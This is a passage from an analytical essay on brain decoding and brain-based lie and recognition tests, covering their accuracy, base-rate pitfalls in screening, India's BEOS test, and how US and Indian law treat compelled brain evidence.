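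Three of the participants silently said sentences that appeared on a screen while a decoder worked in real time. The researchers had trained it on up to an hour of each person's inner speech, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the original sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, the rates ranged from 26 to 54 per cent. A 26 per cent rate means roughly one correction for every four words, which could leave a sentence understandable. The large-vocabulary tests used only 15 to 29 sentences per session, and the software kept retraining during them. For one participant, it retrained using the correct sentence after each attempt, which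 nobody would have for a private thought.

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. One woman memorised a row of three arrows, without being told how to remember them, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The speech area carried information about all three arrows during the delay, probably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". They found no such information when she had to remember only one arrow or copy a line drawing, although her hand movements were similar.

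In another test, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a grid. Kunz and colleagues restricted the decoder's output to numbers, so the evidence of counting was that the numbers tended to rise during each trial. Finally, participants answered prompts in their heads, such as naming a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

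These experiments come closest to reading spontaneous thoughts, but the tasks narrowed what participants were likely to be thinking. A person counting red squares is probably saying numbers to herself. Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding may remain limited to concrete strategies like counting and to explicitly verbal thoughts, because some people may not think privately in words.

### Why the scores can mislead

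Horikawa's 40 per cent for recalled clips is 40 times the score from guessing, but even for the best participants, the right clip did not rank first more than half the time. The task was harder than multiple choice because the program wrote its descriptions without seeing the list of candidates. Still, the score measures only whether a description was closer to the right caption than to 99 others. If only one clip involved swimming, a description could match it by mentioning water and getting everything else wrong. The test also used a list known to contain the right answer, which an interrogator would not have.

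Short lists are even more flattering when their items fall into obvious groups. Zhang and colleagues work through a decoder that recovers an image's category but nothing else about it. Suppose the test images fall into k categories of equal size, and the decoder has to choose between the right image and one other. If the two come from the same category, it can only guess. If they come from different categories, it chooses correctly with probability q. Its expected accuracy over a large set is:

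Accuracy = (1 ÷ k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1 ÷ k) × q

A decoder that recognises only an image's category could score 95 per cent when choosing between two images, if there were ten equally common categories and it never confused them, even though it couldn't tell one dog from another. Scores also depend on the scoring method. One set of reconstructions of imagined images scored 66 per cent with human raters and 42 per cent with an automated comparison, though guessing would score 50 per cent on both.

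Realistic output is not evidence of accuracy. Many image decoders pass a rough prediction to a generator trained on huge numbers of pictures. If the prediction weakly suggests a beach, the generator can add waves and a sunset that the person never imagined. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Shirakawa and colleagues, who obtained convincing pictures from scrambled brain data by generating many images and keeping the best ones.

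A simple check is to run the same decoder on brain activity from the wrong trial and see how far the score drops. Zhang and colleagues propose reporting that drop as a share of the score above chance. In a hypothetical example, a decoder scores 80 per cent with the right recordings and 70 per cent with recordings made while the person imagined other pictures from the same category. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so only 10 of the 30 points above chance, or a third, depend on the particular picture. They have not yet validated this measure. Of the ten earlier studies they checked for a similar control, only one reported it in a fully checkable form.

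Horikawa's results withstand part of this criticism. Decoders he trained on captions with scrambled word order produced incoherent text, so the language model wasn't turning whatever it received into sensible sentences. But he used natural videos, and he concedes the method may favour typical scenes. It is still unknown whether it could distinguish "a man bites a dog" from "a dog bites a man".

### Training without consent and resistance during the scan

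In 2023, a person who didn't want their thoughts decoded had two protections. According to Zhang and colleagues, the language decoder from Tang's group failed when it was trained on other people's brain data or when the participant resisted. An examiner would therefore have needed hours of recordings from the person being tested and their continued cooperation during the test.

The first protection, the need to train a decoder on each person, is getting weaker. In a 2025 follow-up, Tang and Huth reduced the training needed for a new person. Other researchers have found ways to align one person's brain activity with another's, so that a decoder trained on one person can be used on another with less new data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the alignment results they discuss come from consenting people who were perceiving something. Those results show that a decoder may need less of a person's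 time, but they don't show that it can work without that person's cooperation.

There is much less reason to think the second protection is weakening. Horikawa's participants were trying to imagine the clips, and Kunz's wanted to communicate. Kunz's arrow task also suggests a way to resist decoding. When the researchers asked the same woman to remember the arrows as a picture instead of in words, the speech area carried less information about them, and she still made no mistakes. She was following instructions, so this doesn't prove she could have kept a secret from someone determined to get it, but it does show that a person can sometimes make a thought harder for the electrodes to detect without forgetting it.

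People with speech implants have a more immediate problem, because they have already had the surgery and may wear the device every day. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance. Sankaran and Chiong argue in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (2026) that the risk depends on whether a device reads signals of an intention to communicate. Ienca explains that signals for moving the mouth and tongue are closely tied to a deliberate attempt to speak, whereas signals for meaning are active whether or not someone wants to say anything. Kunz and colleagues complicate this distinction, since they found that the speech area also responded when people silently read or listened to words. But they also found that activity differed between trying to speak and imagining it.

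They used this difference to help a decoder treat inner speech as silence. The method worked on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it in live use. For devices meant to decode inner speech, they tested a lock that opened only when the user silently said a keyword. In one participant, it responded correctly 98.75 per cent of the time. Both safeguards protect users from saying things by accident, but a company or police force that controlled the software could presumably switch them off.

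### A result that would change the picture

To show that decoding no longer requires cooperation, researchers would have to recover a thought from someone with a good reason to hide it, and know what she was thinking without relying on her own report. An experiment could give each participant a sentence to memorise, pay her for repeating it correctly after the scan, and pay her more if the decoder failed to recover it. She could earn the first payment only by keeping the sentence in memory, and the second would give her a reason to try every trick that Mecacci and Haselager describe.

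Researchers would have to train the decoder on other people's data or on recordings made while the participant was resisting. It would have to produce the gist of the sentence from a single attempt, without a list of options, and do much worse when given someone else's recording. If independent teams got this result with most of their participants, the argument that people can block decoding by refusing to cooperate would be much weaker. Border screening would also require a sensor that officers could use on a moving queue, which rules out fMRI and surgical implants.

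Even then, the experiment would test only a thought that the participant had to keep in mind. Testing spontaneous thoughts would require another experiment, perhaps one that interrupted people at random and asked them to write down what they had been thinking. A decoder of current thoughts is also limited to what a person is thinking during the recording. If a suspect thought about football scores for the whole session, even a perfect decoder would recover nothing about the crime. To learn what he knew about it, an examiner would have to make him think about it by asking him questions or showing him something connected with it.

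## How well brain tests classify individuals

A brain test used for screening only has to sort people into two groups, such as those who recognise a stolen document and those who don't. This is easier than putting their thoughts into words, and researchers have often reported classifying nine people in ten correctly. But a test this accurate can still be wrong about almost everyone it flags if very few of the people tested belong to the group it is meant to detect.

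### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the mental state whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the state whom it clears. Researchers can measure both in a laboratory, where they know who has the state because they arranged it. An official interpreting a result needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the state. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have it.

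Bayes' rule, which Poldrack used to weigh reverse inferences, connects these quantities:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent. It flags 9 of the 10 spies and a tenth of the other 9,990 employees, which is 999 people. Being flagged therefore raises the probability that an employee is a spy from one in 1,000 to 9 in 1,008, or one in 112. That is some evidence, but if the agency treated it as proof, it would be wrong about 111 of every 112 employees flagged.

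The negative predictive value is 99.99 per cent, mainly because 99.9 per cent of the employees were innocent. Clearing every employee without testing would be correct 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the test.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, because the 999 innocent employees would still fail even if the test caught all 10 spies. If the test caught 9 spies, it could flag only 9 innocent people for half of the flagged employees to be spies, which would take a specificity of about 99.91 per cent. The agency could also retest everyone who failed, and if the errors in the two rounds were independent, about 8 spies and 100 innocent people would fail twice. But someone who failed because of a lasting peculiarity, such as an unusual brain response or a nervous temperament, will probably fail again.

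### What the polygraph figures show

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made the same kind of calculation for a test that American security agencies use. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that the test gives a randomly chosen liar a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person 90 per cent of the time. The council thought the polygraph would do worse in practice. Examiners can choose how suspicious a score has to be before a person fails, so the council calculated the results for two thresholds.

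| Test of 10,000 people, including 10 spies | Spies flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| National Research Council, threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| National Research Council, threshold set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the second threshold, the agency has only 41 people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The council called the choice between these outcomes unacceptable for screening employees at the Department of Energy.

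The same kind of test looks far better in a criminal investigation. If half of the suspects are guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council also considered a weaker test, with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars. Someone who fails it has an 81 per cent chance of being deceptive if half of the people tested are, but only a 0.4 per cent chance if one in 1,000 is. Across the range that the council examined, the base rate made more difference than either the accuracy or the threshold. The base rate for serious threats is very low. The council knew of one major spy caught in the FBI, out of perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history.

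This arithmetic applies equally to a brain scan and to a test of sweat or blood pressure with the same accuracy. It also means that a police force's good experience with a test is not a reason for an airport to adopt it.

The council saw some possible uses for polygraph screening, because people who believe in the test may admit to violations or avoid committing them. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up test, and the council thought a failed polygraph should at most lead to an investigation.

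False alarms may also be more common for some people than for others. There is evidence that truthful people can show the bodily responses expected of liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others suspect them. A test with a specificity of 90 per cent across a whole workforce could therefore have a much lower specificity for some of its members.

### From a group difference to one person

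Much of the evidence offered for brain tests consists of average differences between groups. With enough volunteers, even a small average difference becomes statistically reliable. Suppose a brain response is half a standard deviation higher in anxious people than in calm ones (the standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average). With 200 people in each group, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. But the groups overlap so much that even the best cutoff would classify only about 60 per cent of people correctly, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

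Farah, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Brain Imaging and Brain Privacy*, examined what published scanning methods could reveal about an individual's traits. Their search found 1,875 articles, and 16 studies met their criteria. Each study had examined only one or two brain regions chosen in advance, because searching the whole brain makes chance correlations more likely. Each had also published a scatterplot with one point per volunteer, from which Farah and colleagues read the original values by hand.

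They then calculated the range in which a new person's trait score would fall with 95 per cent probability, before and after a scan. If the correlation between brain activity and the trait, r, is known exactly, the rule is:

Range after the scan = range before the scan × √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.6 is high for psychology, but it narrows the range of a person's likely scores by only 20 per cent. Halving that range requires a correlation of about 0.87. The correlation is also uncertain, which Farah and colleagues allowed for by fitting a model to the individual data points.

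One of the more informative methods measured activity in the anterior cingulate cortex while volunteers did a task with emotional words. A new person whose activity was one standard deviation below average would probably have an extraversion score between 18 and 35. The volunteers' scores ran from 21 to 42, so the scan would suggest little more than that she isn't especially outgoing. The least informative method would place someone's reading span between 2.3 and 5.5, which is wider than the sample's range of 2.0 to 5.0.

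Farah and colleagues reported that a scan would narrow the range by at least a third in seven of the 16 studies and by at least half in three, but the ranges in their table support counts of only four and one. For navigational ability, the table lists a reduction of 64 per cent, but the range shrinks from 0.814 to 0.496, which is 39 per cent. The corrected figures still support their conclusion that scans can already reveal a modest amount about traits, though less strongly. They also warned that unpublished failures might make the published correlations look too strong, and that a correlation found in relaxed volunteers might not hold under the stress of employment screening.

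In one of the 16 studies, by Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues in 2000, twelve volunteers looked at photographs of unfamiliar black and white faces. Their amygdala responses correlated with their results on the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and faces. Farah and colleagues calculated that the scan would reduce the width of a new person's likely range on that test by 15 per cent, from 71.3 to 60.9. An employer would learn slightly more about an applicant's probable score on an indirect measure of attitudes, but still wouldn't know how she treats her colleagues. In another of the 16 studies, the amygdala's response to films of snakes was associated with pessimism.

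### Small samples and predictions of conduct

The studies in that review had between 11 and 27 volunteers. If a sample of 12 shows a correlation of 0.6, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.87. Scott Marek and colleagues reported in 2022 that researchers generally need thousands of participants to establish reproducible links between brain measures and behaviour. One reason is that the true correlations are small. A study needs nearly 800 people to detect a correlation of 0.1 four times out of five. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.1 would narrow the range for a new individual by half of one per cent. A very large study can therefore reliably establish a correlation across a group that is still too weak to be useful for judging a job applicant.

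A 2017 paper reported that fMRI could help identify young people with suicidal thoughts, but it was retracted in 2023. A hospital that had adopted the method before then would have been choosing which patients to monitor based on a result that was later withdrawn.

Predicting crime among convicted offenders has one advantage over screening for spies, because reoffending isn't rare. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reported in 2013 that a brain measure was associated with whether offenders were later rearrested. An association can be large enough to interest researchers but too weak to classify individuals well. In a hypothetical group of 100 prisoners, 30 of the 50 with low activity in some brain region would reoffend if released, compared with 20 of the 50 with high activity. A parole board that held everyone with low activity would detain 20 people who would not have reoffended and release 20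 who would.

The study of forensic psychiatric patients in which imaging raised accuracy from 64 to 82 per cent is more encouraging. If each figure is both the sensitivity and the specificity, and 40 of 100 patients would reoffend, then nearly half of the patients flagged by the 64 per cent test would not reoffend, compared with about a quarter of those flagged by the 82 per cent test. That would be a real improvement if it held up in new patients, but it would not justify scanning the general public. If one person in 100 would commit a violent crime, the 82 per cent test would be wrong about roughly 96 per cent of the people it flagged.

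### Detecting lies with fMRI

Studies of fMRI lie detection have often claimed accuracies of 90 per cent or more, according to *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, and at least two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, offered the service commercially. The volunteers in these studies were willing and reasonably relaxed, and the experimenter had often told them when to lie. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out that a person who lies on instruction does not have to decide whether to be honest and gains nothing by deceiving anyone.

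A more realistic experiment had people lie for money. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, repeatedly showed 33 volunteers two ways of dividing a sum with a partner, such as $10 for the volunteer and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner chose between them without seeing the amounts, based only on a message from the volunteer. In the main game, the message stated which option would earn the partner more, so a volunteer who recommended the selfish option had to lie. In a control game with the same payoffs, the message stated only which option the volunteer would like the partner to choose, so a volunteer could be selfish without saying anything false.

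Lee and colleagues tested a predictor on each volunteer in turn after training it on the other 32. Given two brain images, one averaged over a volunteer's lies and the other over the same volunteer's truthful messages, it distinguished them for 26 of the 33 people, or 78.8 per cent. An interrogator would want to know about a particular statement, and on single messages the predictor scored 56.6 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect discrimination scores 100.

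If the predictor's scores for lies and truths follow normal curves of equal width, 56.6 corresponds to about 55 per cent correct when half of the messages are lies. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* gives the accuracy of unaided human lie detection as roughly 54 per cent.

A worse problem was that the lie predictor also separated selfish messages from generous ones in the control game, where nobody had lied. Lee and colleagues found that its accuracy there, 69.7 per cent on averaged images, was statistically indistinguishable from its accuracy with lies. Much of what looked like a signal of lying apparently reflected selfishness or something that accompanies it, such as weighing up gains.

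They then altered the predictor to ignore the signals that the two games shared. Its score for single messages barely fell, to 56.0, and it could now tell lies from honest selfishness slightly better than chance, with a score of 53.3. This is some evidence that lying produces distinct brain activity, but the signal is far too weak to rely on in judging a witness. The experiment also removed only the confounds that its control game contained. An innocent suspect may be frightened, or may react to an examiner whose tone reveals that he thinks she is guilty. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* warns that such expectations could change the brain activity the scanner records.

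### Detecting recognition with EEG

An examiner can test for recognition, which does not require knowing what lying looks like in the brain. In the usual method, the concealed information test, the suspect might see pictures of several weapons, including a knife that only the killer should recognise.

Rissman and Murphy (2024) describe the EEG version in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*. Most of the pictures are irrelevant items that should mean nothing to anyone tested. The examiner also tells the suspect to watch for an occasional target item, which should evoke a clear P300 in everybody and so confirms that the equipment is working. The knife is the probe, and it appears as rarely as the target. If the suspect recognises the knife, her response to it should resemble her response to the target; otherwise, it should look more like her response to the irrelevant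 weapons.

The analyst repeatedly draws random subsets of the recorded trials and checks whether the average response to the probe exceeds the average response to the irrelevant items. A common rule classifies the suspect as lacking the knowledge unless the probe average is higher in at least 90 per cent of the draws. That percentage measures the consistency of one recording, not the probability that the suspect is guilty, which would depend on the base rate and on how often innocent people produce such recordings.

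In the laboratory, the Concealed Information Test performs much better than lie detection. Versions that measure skin conductance, breathing and heart rate classify 80 to 90 per cent of volunteers correctly, and versions that measure the P300, an EEG response, often exceed 85 per cent. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* cites a meta-analysis in which the average responses of people with and without the concealed knowledge differed by 2.55 standard deviations for the P300 and 1.72 for skin conductance. If each group's responses follow a normal curve of the same width, the best dividing line would classify about 90 per cent of people correctly with the P300 and 81 per cent with skin conductance. EEG therefore seems to improve classification, though a cheaper sensor on the fingers provides most of the benefit.

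In a 2012 review, Farwell, who developed brain fingerprinting, reported 100 per cent accuracy in all of his own work. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012), in *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, called the review misleading and said that it misrepresented the technique's scientific status. One of these critics, Emanuel Donchin, had introduced the resampling analysis with Farwell in 1991.

Accuracy figures also depend on how researchers count inconclusive tests, because some protocols allow a third verdict of "indeterminate". If 20 of 100 tests are indeterminate and 76 of the other 80 are correct, a researcher can report 95 per cent accuracy by excluding the indeterminate results, although only 76 per cent of all the tests gave a correct answer.

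A recognition test also depends heavily on the choice of pictures. Rissman and Murphy give the example of a gun shown among harmless objects, which may evoke a P300 in anyone because it stands out. A gun shown among other weapons should not evoke one, unless the person is a gun enthusiast or guesses that the gun is the item the police care about.

One experiment that used the same test with fMRI found a sensitivity and specificity of 84 per cent. At those rates, screening the 10 spies and 9,990 other employees would flag about 8 spies and 1,598 others, the same numbers as in the council's polygraph example. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports that even fMRI studies with similar procedures have not fully replicated one another's group results.

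False memories are another difficulty. A witness may sincerely believe that she has seen a stranger's face before, and a test that detects the experience of recognition will detect it even though she is mistaken. In a 2010 fMRI study of memory for faces by Jesse Rissman and colleagues, brain activity was a much better guide to whether volunteers thought they had seen a face than to whether they had. An fMRI test of memory might therefore repeat an eyewitness's error and appear to confirm it independently.

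All these tests do worse when the person tested tries to defeat them. Rissman and Murphy think the best EEG protocols lose only a modest amount of accuracy this way, but say researchers need to understand the problem better before courts or police rely on the tests.

Recognition tests are also of little use for screening. The National Research Council noted that an examiner can use them only when there are specific facts to ask about. An airport officer looking for someone who may plan an attack has no such facts.

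### India's BEOS test

For about two decades, Indian police have used a brain test called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS) in criminal investigations. Champadi Raman Mukundan developed the test, which records EEG while the suspect sits silently with eyes closed and listens to statements about the crime. According to Schneier (2008), *India Using Brain Scans to Prove Guilt in Court*, its inventors claim that software can detect whether the suspect is reliving an experience and can distinguish things she did from things she only witnessed.

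BEOS makes a much stronger claim than the P300 test. The P300 test measures recognition by comparing responses to items that differ only in whether the culprit would know them. BEOS is meant to identify the kind of memory a person has while she listens to the investigators' account of the crime. An innocent suspect who has heard that account in repeated interrogations may well imagine the scene as she listens, so the developers would have to show that the software can distinguish imagining from remembering.

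A committee set up by the Indian government reviewed BEOS in 2008 and found it "sub-optimal", according to Moens's *UN warns against technology used to read citizens' minds*. Schneier noted at the time that an expert committee had called the method unscientific and that its findings were not accepted. The test has stayed in use, although Indian courts do not admit its results as evidence. *Brain Signature Profiling Using B.E.O.S* (2019), a presentation by the test's vendor, Axxonet, reports that two state forensic laboratories, in Gandhinagar and Mumbai, tested 605 people in 412 cases. Two-thirds of those people took the test between 2015 and 2018.

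Heavy use of a test doesn't show how often it is wrong. In *Neuro-Psychological Assessment of the Suspect by Applying Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature* (2019), a scientific assistant at Gujarat's forensic directorate set out to verify the principle behind BEOS with four people from real murder cases. The software reported "experiential knowledge" of the crime in all four. The study used about 1,420 probes, but it still tested only four people. A device that always reported experiential knowledge would have produced the same results, so the study can't show how often BEOS clears someone who wasn't there.

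### What a field trial would need to show

A convincing trial would need a way to establish the truth independently of the test. Laboratory researchers know who committed the mock crime because they assigned it, but their volunteers face almost none of the consequences that a real suspect does. In field studies of the polygraph, the consequences are real, but the truth is often unclear. Examiners may already know the evidence against the person. A failed test can also lead to a tougher interrogation and then a confession, which researchers may count as proof that the test was right. The National Research Council concluded that both kinds of study probably overstate accuracy.

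Researchers could reduce these biases by setting the threshold in advance, telling the examiner nothing about the case, and sealing the test result until other evidence had settled the case. They would have to count every test, including inconclusive ones and those of people who did not cooperate. They would also have to investigate a random sample of the people who passed, because an agency that investigates only those who failed won't find the spies it cleared, and its test will seem to catch every spy.

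A study of a brain test's accuracy should draw its participants from the population the institution plans to test, and test them in the same setting. It should also report error rates separately for different groups, because an acceptable average may hide frequent false alarms in some groups, such as people taking psychiatric medication.

Measuring a test's accuracy for rare targets requires very large trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a test wrongly flags fewer than one innocent person in 1,000, researchers would need to test about 3,000 innocent people without a single false alarm. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because real spies are so rare. If a trial contained 10 spies and the test caught 9, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. At one spy per 1,000 employees, a trial with 100 spies would have to include 100,000 people. The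 agency could plant pretend spies instead, but they would have nothing to fear from discovery, which is also the weakness of the laboratory studies.

The trial should also compare the test with the institution's current procedure. An agency could randomly assign people to its usual interview or to the interview plus a scan, then count how many innocent people and real threats each procedure misclassified. Schauer's argument that a flawed test may improve on the guesses of judges and juries needs this kind of evidence, because a scan that is better than chance may still add nothing to an interview.

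A trial of recognition tests in criminal investigations would be much easier to run, because suspects are guilty far more often than travellers or employees are, and DNA or camera footage later settles some of the cases. The laboratories in Gandhinagar and Mumbai could have sealed the results of their 605 BEOS tests and compared them with the outcomes of the cases that other evidence resolved. A hundred such cases, split roughly equally between guilty and innocent suspects, would have been enough to tell whether the test was much better than chance.

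## What courts and human rights law allow in criminal justice

Even if a recognition test did well in such a trial, a court would still have to decide whether the police could use it on a suspect who refused. In the United States, police may not force a suspect to answer questions, but they may have a doctor take his blood. A brain recording is like a blood sample in that his body produces the signal involuntarily and a sensor can collect it without his saying a word. But like questioning, it may reveal what he knows, which is why investigators want it.

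Suppose the police have arrested a man over a warehouse fire and he won't talk. They fit him with an EEG cap and show him pictures of several fuel cans, one of which they found at the scene. If his brain responds only to that can, it is unclear whether he has given evidence against himself or the police have only taken a physical sample.

### Blood and testimony

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". The Supreme Court held in *Schmerber v. California* (1966) that this privilege covers testimony and other communications but not physical evidence. Schmerber had crashed his car while drunk, and a doctor at the hospital took his blood on a police officer's instructions. Prosecutors used the alcohol reading at his trial. Because the reading was physical evidence, the Court rejected his claim that this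 violated the privilege. For the same reason, the state may make a suspect give fingerprints, pose for a photograph, walk, or speak so that a witness can identify his voice.

The Court remarked that a lie detector test, although it measures the body, may really be aimed at getting responses that are "essentially testimonial" rather than physical evidence. The case didn't involve a lie detector, so the remark doesn't bind later courts.

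In *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law* (2013), the law professor Francis Shen thinks judges can apply this distinction to the brain without new doctrine. In his view, the type of evidence depends on what someone wants to learn from the measurement. A scan used to find a tumour would be physical evidence, like a blood sample, but one used to infer a mental state would be testimonial, and the government could not compel it. By that test, the fuel-can recording is testimony even though the suspect never speaks.

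Shen applies the test even when the inference reveals nothing secret. The neuroscientists Frank Tong and Michael Pratte describe a volunteer in a scanner who looks at a painting while a computer identifies it from her brain activity. They don't call this mind reading, because anyone could look over her shoulder and see the painting. They reserve the term for cases where she only imagines a painting. Shen would give both recordings the same constitutional protection, because both are used to infer a mental state.

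His test is simple but hard to reconcile with *Schmerber*. Alcohol in a driver's blood matters partly because it dulls attention and judgement, which are also mental. An EEG showing that a driver was half asleep just after a crash would be much like the blood test, and it is hard to see why the blood test should count as physical evidence and the EEG as testimony. It may be better to distinguish conditions such as drowsiness from what someone knows or believes. Michael Pardo and Amanda Pustilnik, two of the legal scholars Shen discusses, make roughly this distinction.

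### How scholars expect judges to rule

Shen also collected predictions from 15 authors or pairs of authors, about a third of whom were law students. Ten thought the Fifth Amendment would protect people from compelled brain tests of this kind, at least when the tests reveal what someone knows or thinks. Three were uncertain, and two thought it would not.

Aaron Hurd, one of the two dissenters, argued that a suspect taking such a test isn't testifying, because it doesn't require him to make any deliberate, controlled response. The other, Benjamin Holley, considered brain-based lie detection physical evidence that the state may compel if the technology poses no undue risk of harm. On the other side, Erich Taylor compared the EEG recognition test to a police interrogation. John New thought that letting the state extract from a person's brain what he had refused to say would contradict the history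 and spirit of the amendment.

New's argument is stronger than Hurd's in the fuel-can case, because the privilege would protect suspects very little if the police could get the same answer by showing a silent suspect a picture. But Hurd does identify a real difference, since a person under interrogation can choose to stay silent or lie, while someone whose brain responds automatically cannot. The privilege has traditionally spared suspects from having to make that choice.

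Shen's tally may overstate how much existing law protects suspects. He counts Dov Fox among the ten, but quotes him as saying that the distinction between physical and testimonial evidence is "unlikely to protect" a suspect from compelled fMRI or EEG. Fox thinks the distinction depends on a mistaken separation of mind from body, and he bases the right to silence on a person's control over his own thoughts. His view is a reason to change the doctrine and gives little support to Shen's claim that judges can leave the doctrine unchanged.

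Farahany also thinks the existing distinction is inadequate. In "Incriminating Thoughts" (2012), she replaces it with a spectrum of evidence. According to Shen's summary, the privilege would not cover a scan of the brain's structure or automatic functioning, but would cover an utterance that the state compelled. The fuel-can test is hard to place on this spectrum because the suspect can't help recognising the can, so his response looks automatic, but it interests the police only because of what he remembers.

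Farahany concludes that neither the Fifth Amendment nor the Fourth, which limits searches, adequately protects mental privacy. Shen calls her case for rethinking the law the most persuasive of its kind but doubts that courts need to rethink it yet. He limits his claim to technology that existed in 2013 or seemed likely to exist soon after. Decoders have improved a great deal since then, but this may not affect his Fifth Amendment argument much, because recovering whole sentences would be an even clearer case of reading mental content than testing for one brainwave.

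### When the police could get a warrant

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, whether or not the evidence is testimonial. Judges ask whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Pardo considers the analysis of compelled brain tests fairly straightforward. Courts already treat taking blood or urine as a search, and Shen argues that people surely have as much privacy in their brain cells as in these fluids.

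Pustilnik argues that people do not lose their privacy in the brain's electrical signals just because EEG electrodes can detect them at the scalp. She cites *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by measuring the heat coming off it with a thermal imager. She compares that heat to the electrical signals that a living brain continuously gives off.

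But the Fourth Amendment allows a search if a judge issues a warrant based on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. With a warrant, the police may be able to compel the fuel-can recording if it is physical evidence, as they can compel a blood sample, but if it is testimony, the suspect keeps the privilege against self-incrimination.

A grand jury, which investigates crimes and decides whether to bring charges, can often demand evidence without showing probable cause. If it demanded brain evidence, Pustilnik suggests, a court would have to weigh the state's need for that evidence against the witness's and society's interest in mental privacy. Shen adds that the court should ask how much investigators would learn from the measurement. The blood test in *Schmerber* clearly bore on whether the driver was drunk, but a brain scan may reveal little about the mental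 state in question. There is also precedent for refusing such demands, because in 1993 a federal court in Kentucky would not let a grand jury obtain a man's blood by subpoena and told the government to show probable cause.

The police might also want to use a brain test to justify a further search. An employee who failed the test in the spy-screening example had only a one in 112 chance of being a spy. Courts don't set a fixed percentage for probable cause, but one in 112 is surely too low to justify searching someone's home.

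Holley thought brain-based lie detection might be lawful at borders and airports, where warrant rules are looser, even though the Fourth Amendment would generally prevent it elsewhere. Officials at borders and airports also have an interest in screening many people they have no particular reason to suspect.

Farahany fears that governments may one day collect information from a suspect's brain without the suspect noticing. She argues that the law should protect the secrecy of information as well as a person's seclusion, and she borrows ideas from intellectual property law to show how it could. Shen replies that MRI and EEG are unlike a wiretap because a suspect would notice them. An MRI scanner can reach 130 decibels and the person inside has to lie very still, while EEG requires someone to place electrodes carefully on the scalp. He accepts that he would need to revise his Fourth Amendment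 analysis if secret collection became possible.

### Two American cases in which the defendant wanted the test

In the best-known American cases, the defendants themselves offered the brain evidence, so these cases give little guidance on compulsion. In 2010, a federal trial court in Tennessee excluded expert testimony about the defence's fMRI lie test in *United States v. Semrau*. It applied the *Daubert* test and relied on widespread scientific doubt about how much fMRI data could prove. The court did not have to decide whether the government could have scanned Semrau against his will.

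Harrington took Farwell's brain fingerprinting test and later won a new trial, but the Iowa Supreme Court granted the trial on other grounds, so *Harrington v. State* doesn't show that appeal judges accepted the test.

These cases protect people from brain tests less than they might seem to. The decision in *Semrau* depended on the state of the science, so a defendant or prosecutor with a better-validated test could ask a court to rule differently. A suspect who objects to having his brain read at all would need a ruling on the Fifth Amendment, and an accurate test would make that ruling more urgent.

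### India's ruling on forced tests

In 2010, two years after Aditi Sharma was convicted following a BEOS test, India's Supreme Court ruled on compelled testing in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), the court held that forcing someone to undergo a polygraph, narcoanalysis or the Brain Electrical Activation Profile breaches the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. In narcoanalysis, an examiner questions a person who is under the influence of a drug, and the Brain Electrical Activation Profile is an EEG test related to BEOS.

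An injection alters the person's mental state, a polygraph measures sweat and breathing, and an EEG records voltages on the scalp, but investigators use all three to get information from someone who may not want to give it. The court's decision to treat them alike is therefore closer to Shen's approach, which depends on what investigators infer, than to a rule based on what the instrument measures.

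Reports differ on how far the ban on BEOS evidence goes. Moens writes that the results are inadmissible in Indian courts. Inside BCI makes the narrower claim that they can't be admitted on their own. If that is right, a voluntary test might still help the prosecution by leading the police to other evidence, such as a hidden weapon.

Voluntary tests remain lawful if the suspect consents before a magistrate, and some suspects ask for BEOS to clear their names. The magistrate can check that the police have not threatened the suspect, but cannot stop them from treating a refusal as a sign of guilt. Because there is no good evidence that BEOS is accurate, an innocent person who volunteers takes a risk that nobody can measure.

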